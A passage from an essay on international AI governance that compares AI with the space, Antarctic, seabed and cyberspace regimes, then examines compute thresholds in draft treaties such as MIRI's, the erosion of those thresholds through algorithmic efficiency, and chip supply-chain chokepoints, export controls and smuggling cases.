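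The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, uses the same vocabulary. It argues that governments have to collaborate because people can replicate AI goods and services and deploy them almost anywhere, so AI's influence crosses borders. It then calls for a collective effort to ensure AI "as a public good", with an emphasis on making it accessible and equitable. This is an aim, since nobody would need to ensure accessibility if AI were already accessible.

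A treaty's wording matters to governments that want a share of the gains. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", which guarantees every state the freedom to go there but no share of what others bring back. The Moon Agreement uses the stronger phrase "common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international regime to manage the Moon's resources and share the benefits. Common Wealth counted only 17 ratifications of the agreement in 2025 and noted that Saudi Arabia had recently left. Industrialised states also had the seabed scheme weakened. Common heritage has therefore had the least success where rich states expected to pay for it, and the states that would pay for it in AI already lead the field.

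Most recent UN activity has been about giving countries a say in the rules for AI, a more modest goal than common ownership. Chesterman cites a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, for which he was principal researcher, on some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven wealthy democracies of the G7 took part in all of them, while more than a hundred states took part in none. After the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the UN reported a speaker's demand that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Countries can have a say in the rules without owning AI in common, just as the states with a vote on Antarctica don't own the continent.

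The proposed institutions are correspondingly modest. Chesterman notes that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General only to propose an office to coordinate the UN's existing work on AI. A proposed treaty-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, discussed on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, would go further by monitoring safety standards, helping to transfer technology and trying to prevent the concentration of AI capabilities. But it would still work through agreements between governments, which would keep authority over their own firms.

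### Cyberspace in the 1990s

Lawyers argued over the same question when the internet became popular. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, responded to an American law on online indecency with a declaration telling governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather".

*Law And Borders* (Johnson and Post, 1996) made a legal case for the idea, arguing that national law works because location matters in four ways. A government has power over the people on its territory, the effects of what people do fall mostly nearby, the people affected are the ones whose consent makes a law legitimate, and travellers know that new rules apply when they cross a border. All four links weaken on the internet, because a message costs the same and arrives as quickly wherever it goes, and users often don't know where the other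 party is.

Johnson and Post illustrated the problem with the attorney general of Minnesota, who claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign website because a local resident had used it. By that logic, Singapore or Iraq could regulate any American company with a website. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place. Its border would be the screens and passwords that people pass through to get online, and its users would make its law. Courts would defer to that law unless it harmed the vital interests of outsiders, much as they already defer in some matters to foreign law and to the internal rules of churches, clubs and stock exchanges.

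This proposal about how lawyers should treat cyberspace rested on a prediction that national regulation of the internet would be largely futile. Critics attacked that prediction. In *Cyberspace Sovereignty?*, Wu (1997) responded to the claim that nobody can stop electrons at a border. He wrote that it seemed equally true that cyberspace is "a hardware world", and that governments can regulate hardware. This is an early form of the argument that a treaty should govern chips because it can't easily govern models.

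Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, argued that the novelty of cyberspace was overstated. Online transactions, like trade by post or telephone, involve people in one territory dealing with people in another, and a state where harm occurs has a legitimate interest in regulating its cause. Overlapping laws were already normal. For example, the US Supreme Court had applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England, because that conduct had substantial effects in the United States. Goldsmith accepted that people online could often choose their own rules for contracts, but he thought self-regulation made much less sense for laws that protect third parties, such as criminal law, because the parties to a deal cannot be allowed to waive them.

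Goldsmith claimed only that national regulation was feasible and legitimate, and took no position on whether it was wise. Post replied in 2002, and Holland, in *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace?*, dates the exchange to 1996–2002. Krishnamurthy describes a scholarly consensus by about 2000 that cyberspace was not a *res communis*. By 2002 governments had largely settled the practical question by enforcing old laws online and writing new ones, and China was building filters to block some foreign content. In a 2006 book, Goldsmith and Wu explained how a government that can't reach a foreign website can still put pressure on the people, firms and equipment inside its borders.

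National control of the internet was never complete. Krishnamurthy cites the legal scholar Peter Swire's distinction between elephants and mice. Elephants are companies such as Google and Microsoft, which are too large to hide from the authorities where they operate. Mice are spammers and scam artists, who are small, numerous and hard to catch. In AI, OpenAI and Google are elephants, and someone who retrains a downloaded model at home is a mouse. The internet precedent suggests that national law will reach the firms that train the largest models but will often miss the people who misuse published ones.

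### What governments decided about cyberspace

The idea of a digital commons outlived the academic debate, partly because governments liked it. The US Defense Department's 2005 homeland defence strategy listed cyberspace among the global commons, alongside international waters and space. Canada's 2010 cyber security strategy did much the same. Scholars also kept looking for models in other fields. *From Nuclear War to Net War* (Shackelford 2009), for example, examines analogies for cyber attacks in international law.

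Franzese argued against treating cyberspace as a commons. Cyberspace needs cables, servers and other equipment, all located in the territory of some state. Online trade needs enforceable law. Governments also have an interest in what their citizens see online, as when France applied its law on Nazi memorabilia to a foreign website, and in protecting the power grids and banks that depend on computer networks. He conceded that states could still agree to share sovereignty over cyberspace, but doubted that the early internet's ideals would persuade them to.

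States did not choose to treat cyberspace as a commons. In 2013 a UN group of governmental experts reported that state sovereignty applies to how states behave online and to their jurisdiction over digital infrastructure on their territory. A second report repeated this in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed that report in December. Krishnamurthy reviewed statements by at least 30 national governments and one regional organisation. All but Kazakhstan's affirm that territorial sovereignty applies in cyberspace, and that exception may be due to a poor machine translation. Canada now calls the principle "axiomatic".

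They agree on much less beyond the principle. France considers that another state's unauthorised intrusion into its systems can violate its sovereignty. New Zealand would require significant harm, and the African Union would require none. Of the 30 national statements, 21 also acknowledge the importance of keeping the internet free, open and global, and about 70 states pledged to do so in a 2022 declaration. Krishnamurthy argues that this goal conflicts with full territorial sovereignty, which lets a state cut its network off from everyone else's.

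Krishnamurthy's solution is to borrow from the law of the sea's rules for coastal waters, not its rules for the commons. A coastal state has full authority on land and progressively less further out to sea, where other states keep certain rights, such as passage. He would give states similarly graded powers over the internet, limited by the rights of users and other states. Applied to AI, a scheme like this would leave a data centre under its host government but restrict what that government could allow inside it. He offers the proposal as a direction for future law, and no state has adopted it.

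A narrower proposal avoids the question of ownership. *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2025), by Samuel White of the National University of Singapore, proposes copying the Outer Space Treaty's rules on responsibility. States would answer for harmful cyber operations launched from their territory, whether officials or private hackers carried them out. White does not ask anyone to treat cyberspace as a commons. But he underrates how much harder it is to trace a cyberattack than a rocket launch. Other states can usually see who launched a rocket, while a hacker can route an attack through a third country. White suggests asking where an attack started instead of who carried it out, which only helps if investigators can establish where it started.

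The rule that makes states answerable for what their firms do in space doesn't depend on space being ownerless. It may be easier to apply on national territory, where a government already has police and courts. An AI treaty could make each state answerable for the models that firms train in its data centres without first declaring AI a commons. The history of cyberspace gives little reason to expect such a declaration anyway. Governments insisted on sovereignty over the internet even though it seemed to its users to have no location, and the large data centres that train AI models are much easier to locate.

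## Boundaries on a map and thresholds of computation

A treaty boundary establishes in advance which acts the rules cover, so governments don't have to argue about each ship or rocket. The critics' second premise is that AI has no such boundary. To test it, we need to know how clear the three treaties' boundaries are and whether an amount of computation could serve as one for AI.

### How exact the physical lines are

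The Antarctic Treaty has the clearest boundary, 60 degrees South, which a navigator can locate to within metres. But governments found it unsuitable for regulating fishing, because krill and fish live in cold water that extends north to the Antarctic Convergence, where it sinks beneath warmer water. The Convergence shifts, but the 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life lists a set of coordinates and treats the fixed line joining them as the Convergence.

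The UN's space committee has discussed where outer space begins since the 1960s without settling the question. Some states want a fixed line, often at 100 kilometres, while others, including the United States, see no need for one. American agencies have counted people as astronauts once they pass 50 miles, or about 80 kilometres, so a tourist flight that peaks at 85 kilometres reaches space by the American measure but not by the 100-kilometre one.

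This gap has done little harm, because air resistance quickly brings down anything orbiting much below 150 kilometres. A nuclear weapon in orbit would be in space by any definition. A more serious dispute arose in 1976, when several equatorial countries claimed the part of the geostationary orbit above their territory, about 36,000 kilometres up. They argued partly that outer space had no valid definition, but other states did not accept the claim.

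The edge of the Area depends on geology. A coastal state has rights over the seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and further if it can show that its continental margin extends beyond that. The Law of the Sea Convention locates the margin's outer edge with formulas based on sediment thickness and distance from the foot of the continental slope. A commission of scientists reviews each claim, and the limits a state sets based on its recommendations are final. Pending claims leave the edge uncertain off some coasts, but much of the mining interest is in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, far from most of the disputed edges.

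A treaty can therefore tolerate a vague boundary if most of the acts it regulates happen well away from it. This requirement is weaker than the objection assumes, but it may be harder to meet for AI than for space. Satellites stay far above the disputed altitudes for physical reasons, while a developer who wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to work just below a legal threshold.

### A line drawn in computation

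A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is a usable boundary because developers can estimate the total before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. It is also somewhat related to danger, since models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the AI treaty proposals made since 2023 and find that most use a compute threshold.

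Treaties have set limits by quantity before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. That limit applied anywhere on their territory, so it did not depend on a commons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published the most detailed proposal for AI. It argues that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November, contains a full draft, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join later. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

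The draft has three limits on computation:

- **10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.** Smaller training runs need no report or approval. Above this amount, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques from an approved list.
- **10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.** Nobody may use more than this for post-training, which means further training of a finished model. This limit is aimed at models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their weights are public, so the draft tries only to prevent large modifications.
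- **10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.** All training above this amount is banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The top limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. The largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because they expect training methods to improve.

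The unit of computation needs a definition, because chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also bans systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but counts 32-bit operations. If officials converted by bit length, four 8-bit operations would equal one 32-bit operation, so Miotti's limit would allow 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> 8-bit operations, each of which the MIRI draft counts in full. Negotiators can settle the definition in a sentence, as they did with the Antarctic Convergence.

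### What sixteen chips can do

The MIRI draft would also require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors and technical devices would check how the owner used the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Smaller groups could stay where they are, without monitoring.

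The two kinds of limit are meant to work together. The H100's top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and it doubles in 8-bit arithmetic. With 16 chips running at half their top speed, the times are:

| Training computation | 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (monitoring starts) | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (post-training limit) | 73 days | 146 days |
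| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (limit for all training) | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues use the 8-bit figures and call them realistic but optimistic. On these figures, the owner of an undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the level of the general ban. The drafters accept the first risk because models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and they think two years is too long to be practical.

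The calculation assumes that the 16 chips work alone. A hundred such groups working together without loss of efficiency would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days. The draft covers this case by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or are networked to work on the same task. But someone training a model across a hundred small sites would be unlikely to declare them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests measures such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, concedes that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

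### Whether the line holds still

The Antarctic Treaty applies to the area south of 60° South, which is the same today as it was in 1959. A compute threshold also stays the same on paper, but the models that can be trained below it become more capable, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, which is exactly the limit. If the computation required falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will be 10<sup>24</sup>/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP after *t* years.

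| Yearly efficiency gain | Computation needed after two years | Treatment under the MIRI draft | Time until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Monitored | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Monitored | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Monitored | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | No report needed | 1.1 years |

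With sixfold efficiency gains, a run at the ban threshold will within two years need little enough computation to be permitted, though monitored. Monitoring still gives some protection, because the smaller run depends on new techniques and inspectors would reject any that are not on the approved list. That protection ends once the run needs less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, because nobody has to report runs that small.

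It ends sooner for someone willing to cheat. Sixteen undeclared chips, which would have needed two years for the original run, could complete 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 20 days. At threefold gains, they would need about 81 days.

All of this depends on the yearly rate of gain, which is very uncertain. The MIRI draft assumes a threefold gain per year. The International AI Safety Report cites a 2024 study that found gains of roughly two to six times, and Barnett gives estimates from three to sixty times.

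The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with computation when the training methods stay the same. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate was that the computation needed for a given score falls sixfold each year, but the range ran from no gain to fiftyfold.

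Much of the variation in the estimates comes from the choice of Llama family. The first two families imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, and the third about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

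They also assume that the rate is the same for small and large training runs, which may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and, after adding estimates from other research, could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had an eightfold advantage over its predecessor at one level of performance and a 29-fold advantage at a more demanding level. Much of the progress therefore seems to have come from methods that help mainly in large runs.

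If this holds generally, a cap on training computation would also slow its own erosion. Gundlach and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their figures. If the gain over eleven years were less than a hundredfold, a capability that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would still need more than 10<sup>22</sup> at the end of that time. However, the models in their experiments had at most 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than current leading models, and a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may be large enough to benefit from many of the newer methods. Their result is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates, but not to assume that the threshold will hold.

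The same arithmetic applies to the most capable models. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would come within the permitted 10<sup>24</sup> in 2.6 years. Finke (2026) says in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation would not by itself pause AI development, even if set below what developers commonly use, because better data and methods would still improve the models.

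### Gains after the main training run

A threshold on training computation also misses some of the ways developers improve a finished model. They can train it further, or let it run longer on each question, as current "reasoning" models do. The second method, called inference scaling, raises capability without changing the weights. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived.

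The MIRI draft counts further training of an existing model as training, but not techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Its definitions would also let someone download a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and spend up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP modifying it, which takes a week on 16 chips, without telling anyone.

Scholefield and colleagues report that writers on thresholds disagree about whether to count the computation used to run a model after training. Counting it would bring the total closer to what a model can do. But a developer can estimate training computation in advance, whereas the computation spent running a model depends on how people use it. Officials could not tell on the day of release which side of the threshold a model would end up on, so the threshold would lose its main advantage as a boundary.

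Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on a great deal of hardware, that hardware may already be in monitored data centres, which would be a partial safeguard. If a few chips are enough, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which Barnett considers much harder.

### Three replies and their costs

Both draft treaties allow the threshold to be lowered. Miotti's has a yearly conference to review the limits, and states explicitly that dangerous AI will need less computation over time. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would test new models and propose changes. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would lapse unless the United States and China both approved it.

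This veto could do more damage than the one in the Antarctic Treaty. The Antarctic ban on military bases stays as strong as before if the parties can't agree on a new measure, but an existing compute threshold excludes less each year if the United States and China can't agree to lower it.

Lower thresholds also require inspectors to look for smaller clusters. To keep the same protection at threefold annual gains, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. At sixfold annual gains, it would fall to less than half an H100 after two years, which is within the range of consumer computers. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their limit of 16 is already a compromise with what inspectors could find.

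The threshold might also have to rise, because states would want to relax the limits if researchers learned to build advanced AI safely. Finke examines how a treaty could provide for this and finds that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe. Antarctica and space do not have this problem of a moving threshold, because states can relax a rule there without moving the boundary.

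If better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation, a threshold becomes less effective, and states could try to stop research into those methods. The MIRI draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish any research it banned. Scher and colleagues point out that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

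The drawback is that research would be restricted, whereas the Antarctic and space treaties leave it free. The MIRI drafters say that they are "not excited" about restricting research, but consider it necessary. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain free. Officials would still have to decide which projects advance AI in general, and many useful methods advance both general AI and specific applications.

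Enforcing research limits is also hard. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But Barnett warns that states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, that researchers may move to countries outside the agreement, and that limits on human researchers will matter much less if AI systems can do the research.

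**Using the threshold only as a first filter.** On this view, the threshold only identifies the models that officials should examine more closely, and tests of what each model can do determine what happens next. Setting the threshold too low is then a less serious mistake, because a harmless model that crosses it is released after some tests. The tests don't help if the threshold is too high, because nobody examines a dangerous model that falls below it.

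Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has said the tests cannot certify a model as safe. Developers can run the most informative tests only once a model exists. Barnett argues that if those tests show the model is dangerous, no one could prove to other states that the developer had deleted every copy. A filter therefore works better for rules on releasing a model than for rules meant to prevent its creation.

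### The thresholds in current law

Existing laws use thresholds as filters. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

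In the United States, President Biden's executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold.

These thresholds are ten and a hundred times higher than the limit in the MIRI draft's general ban, and crossing them is legal. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year, according to the International AI Safety Report. About 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025, two years after GPT-4 became the first. A legislature that wants to regulate only the most advanced models therefore has reason to raise its threshold over time, while a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower it.

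The laws show that governments will accept an amount of computation as a legal boundary, at least when crossing it triggers duties rather than a ban. They are weaker evidence that states could agree to keep lowering that boundary, because none of the laws requires this.

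## Points of entry, from launch sites to chip factories

A compute threshold is useful only if governments can stop the people who want to cross it. The critics' third premise is that AI has no point at which governments could do this. Every activity has access points, but most of them give nobody much power. Drivers need fuel, for example, but no petrol station can keep a driver off the road, because the driver can go to another one. An access point becomes a chokepoint when so few parties control it that they can deny access.

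### Who can reach orbit, the ice and the ocean floor

About ten powers can launch satellites into orbit on their own rockets: the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Iran, North Korea and the European countries that launch together from French Guiana. More than a dozen companies have also reached orbit, and SpaceX alone made about half of the world's orbital launches in 2025. Even with that share, SpaceX is not a chokepoint, because most customers it turns away can try another company or country.

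The Outer Space Treaty gives no international body a say in who may launch. Each government licenses its own launches and reports the launched objects to the UN afterwards. The main effort to limit who can obtain rockets is the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which 35 governments coordinate export controls on missiles and their parts. The regime has no connection with the legal status of space.

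Most ships and aircraft bound for Antarctica leave from five cities: Ushuaia in Argentina, Punta Arenas in Chile, Cape Town, Hobart and Christchurch. All five are in countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and their governments could make the journey very difficult if they acted together. The treaty requires each party to tell the others in advance about expeditions by its own ships and citizens, and about any that set out from its territory, but it doesn't require the five governments to restrict travel together. Governments issue permits under their own laws, and the Consultative Parties don't vote on individual trips. Around 100,000 tourists now go in a typical season.

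Of the three, only the deep seabed has an access point that a treaty body controls. A mining company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a state, and either can refuse. But the barrier is only legal, since any suitable ship can sail to the site, and one firm has already applied for an American licence instead.

High costs have limited how many people reach space and Antarctica, but those costs have been falling. Neither treaty has collapsed as more people arrived, because the best-known prohibitions concern things that only governments were likely to do, such as claiming territory or building military bases. The premise about access points is therefore a good objection to a licensing system for AI like the seabed's, and a weaker one to a short list of prohibitions like those for space. It still applies to prohibitions to some extent, because a person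 who downloads a capable model may be able to do exactly what a treaty forbids, unlike a tourist in Antarctica, who is in no position to build a missile base.

### The case for controlling compute

Advocates of controlling compute accept that a published model has no access points, and move the control to an earlier step. The fullest version of their argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, several universities and research institutes. They argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI:

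- **Detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- **Excludable.** Anyone who wants to use AI chips must own them or rent them from a cloud company, and whoever holds the chips can cut a user off.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and look up each type's speed, memory and connections to other chips.
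- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** Very few companies can carry out some of the steps in making an AI chip.

Sastry and colleagues then rate the other inputs to AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled staff | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
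| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and some of them combine very different cases. The "medium" rating for how easily an owner can keep others from using a trained model covers both a model on a company's own servers and one that anybody can download. The low rating for algorithms is consistent with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption.

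Governments can limit the total amount of computation by limiting the supply of chips, because a chip occupied by one user's work is unavailable to others. They cannot ration published ideas in this way.

Regulators more often control how people use a product than how firms make it. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to start with how AI is made. Running a single copy of a model takes few chips, so officials would miss many of the people doing it. The harm may also spread far beyond where the model is run, for example if it helped someone design a pathogen.

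Sastry and colleagues want to regulate only the high-end chips that firms use in AI data centres. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) cites their estimate that these make up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The narrow scope spares laptops, phones and most servers. But the researchers acknowledge that as training methods improve, dangerous capabilities will come within reach of ordinary hardware, which the rules would not cover. They expect controls on compute to delay this spread, and they want governments to use the delay to build defences.

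### The supply chain

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jacob's Bloomberg article *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. ASML plans to raise its capacity for the main type by 30% next year, to about 85 machines. It can't meet the demand it expects in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to place orders for 2030. The newest type costs $400 million per machine.

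Few industries other than chipmaking depend on equipment that one firm makes in such small numbers. An international body could keep a register of every EUV machine, with its owner and address, and update it a few times a week.

Chipmakers then use these machines to fabricate the chips. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. TSMC still dominated in mid-2025. Its main rivals at this level are Samsung and Intel, and Intel is trying to win more outside customers. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

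Competition has grown most in the design of AI chips. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in the early 2020s and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), still dominated the AI market this October. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, but the supply chain remains almost as narrow because TSMC makes most of those chips too.

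Many more companies join the supply chain after the chips are fabricated. Server makers build the chips into machines, and distributors, resellers and freight companies move them around the world. The chain narrows again at the end, because a few large cloud companies own much of the computing capacity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, the size used to train GPT-4.

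Belfield thinks governments could start a useful registry of AI chips with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list dates from 2024, and a registry now would have to add at least the firms that have built very large data centres since. It would also need to add server makers and resellers, because that is usually where chips go missing.

The most ambitious plan to use these chokepoints comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Their "Compute Pause Button" would let governments stop large training runs. Governments would limit chip production and exports, track chips from factory to owner, and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. The chips would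 also have built-in limits on how much computation they can do without permission.

Al Ramiah and colleagues hope that this would make forbidden training runs technically impossible or prohibitively difficult. That goes further than their evidence, since they concede that many of the mechanisms, especially changes to the hardware, aren't ready for use. Features added to new chips also wouldn't restrain people who own older ones.

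### How long the chokepoint lasts

Critics doubt that control over chip factories can lead to lasting control over AI. They point to smuggling, chips already in use, China's own chip industry, training spread across several sites and the ease of copying a finished model.

Firms have already bought millions of AI chips, and a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed amount of computation has to cover them, at least until they wear out. An export control meant to keep one country ahead of another can largely ignore them. Belfield argues that these chips matter less than they seem to, because they go out of date within a few years and a company that can't buy new ones soon falls behind. He is right about competition, but an old chip still does as many calculations per second as it did when new. The H100 came out in 2022 and is no longer Nvidia's best chip, yet the MIRI draft agreement counts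 every one toward its limit of 16.

**Smuggling.** Since 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, although President Trump relaxed some of these controls in 2025. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore, to which such exports need no licence. They say some of the buyers belonged to the Chinese government. Lui has not yet stood trial.

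The indictment mentions one order of 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 216 chips, more than 13 times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. On the draft's assumptions about speed, they would take about 54 days to complete 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which its general ban begins. At the same price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. The real shipments also included older chips, and nothing in the reports suggests that the buyers put all the chips in one place.

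In a larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over servers worth at least $2.5 billion, a figure from Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026). One of them, a co-founder of the company, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In September, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over exports of a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

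In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found little diversion of chips. The sums in these cases are still small beside Nvidia's total sales, but they cover only the schemes that investigators discovered. How much diversion matters depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to slow a rival's AI industry can still work if a few per cent of the chips are diverted, but one successful shipment is enough to defeat a rule meant to stop anyone from secretly assembling a few hundred chips.

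Chips could be made easier to trace. Belfield describes a check in which a trusted computer sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close by. Light takes about 27 milliseconds to cover the 8,000 kilometres from Europe to China. Belfield says a chip diverted between them would take only a few microseconds longer to answer, which is thousands of times too short, so the method is more promising than he suggests. It would work only on chips with the necessary security features, and only if their owners kept them connected.

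China is trying to build its own supply chain, and American export controls have given it more reason to. Huawei already designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, manufactures them. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, but it sells older machines there and expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Chipmakers can use older machines to make fairly advanced chips, though less efficiently.

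Experts disagree about how soon China could have an independent chip supply chain. Belfield wrote in 2024 that it was years if not decades away. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls the present concentration "temporary" and says Chinese companies can be expected to catch up in time. Neither gives a date precise enough for a treaty negotiator to rely on.

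Chinese success in chipmaking would, however, matter less for a treaty than for export controls, which fail once China can make everything itself. A treaty that China had joined could cover Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and there would still be few of them. There would be two chokepoints instead of one, with each side holding one. Other countries could no longer force China to accept rules by threatening to withhold chips.

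**Several sites.** Developers can also divide a training run between data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way. This weakens limits on the size of a cluster and makes the run harder to recognise from any one building. The developer still needs at least as many chips, and usually more, because the sites lose time waiting for each other, so controls on chip sales would still work. Belfield nonetheless says that big advances in this kind of training would make his proposals much less attractive.

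All these controls end once a model is trained. Sastry and colleagues consider published weights a serious threat to any regime based on chips, because someone with moderate skill can use the model without the large amount of compute needed to train it.

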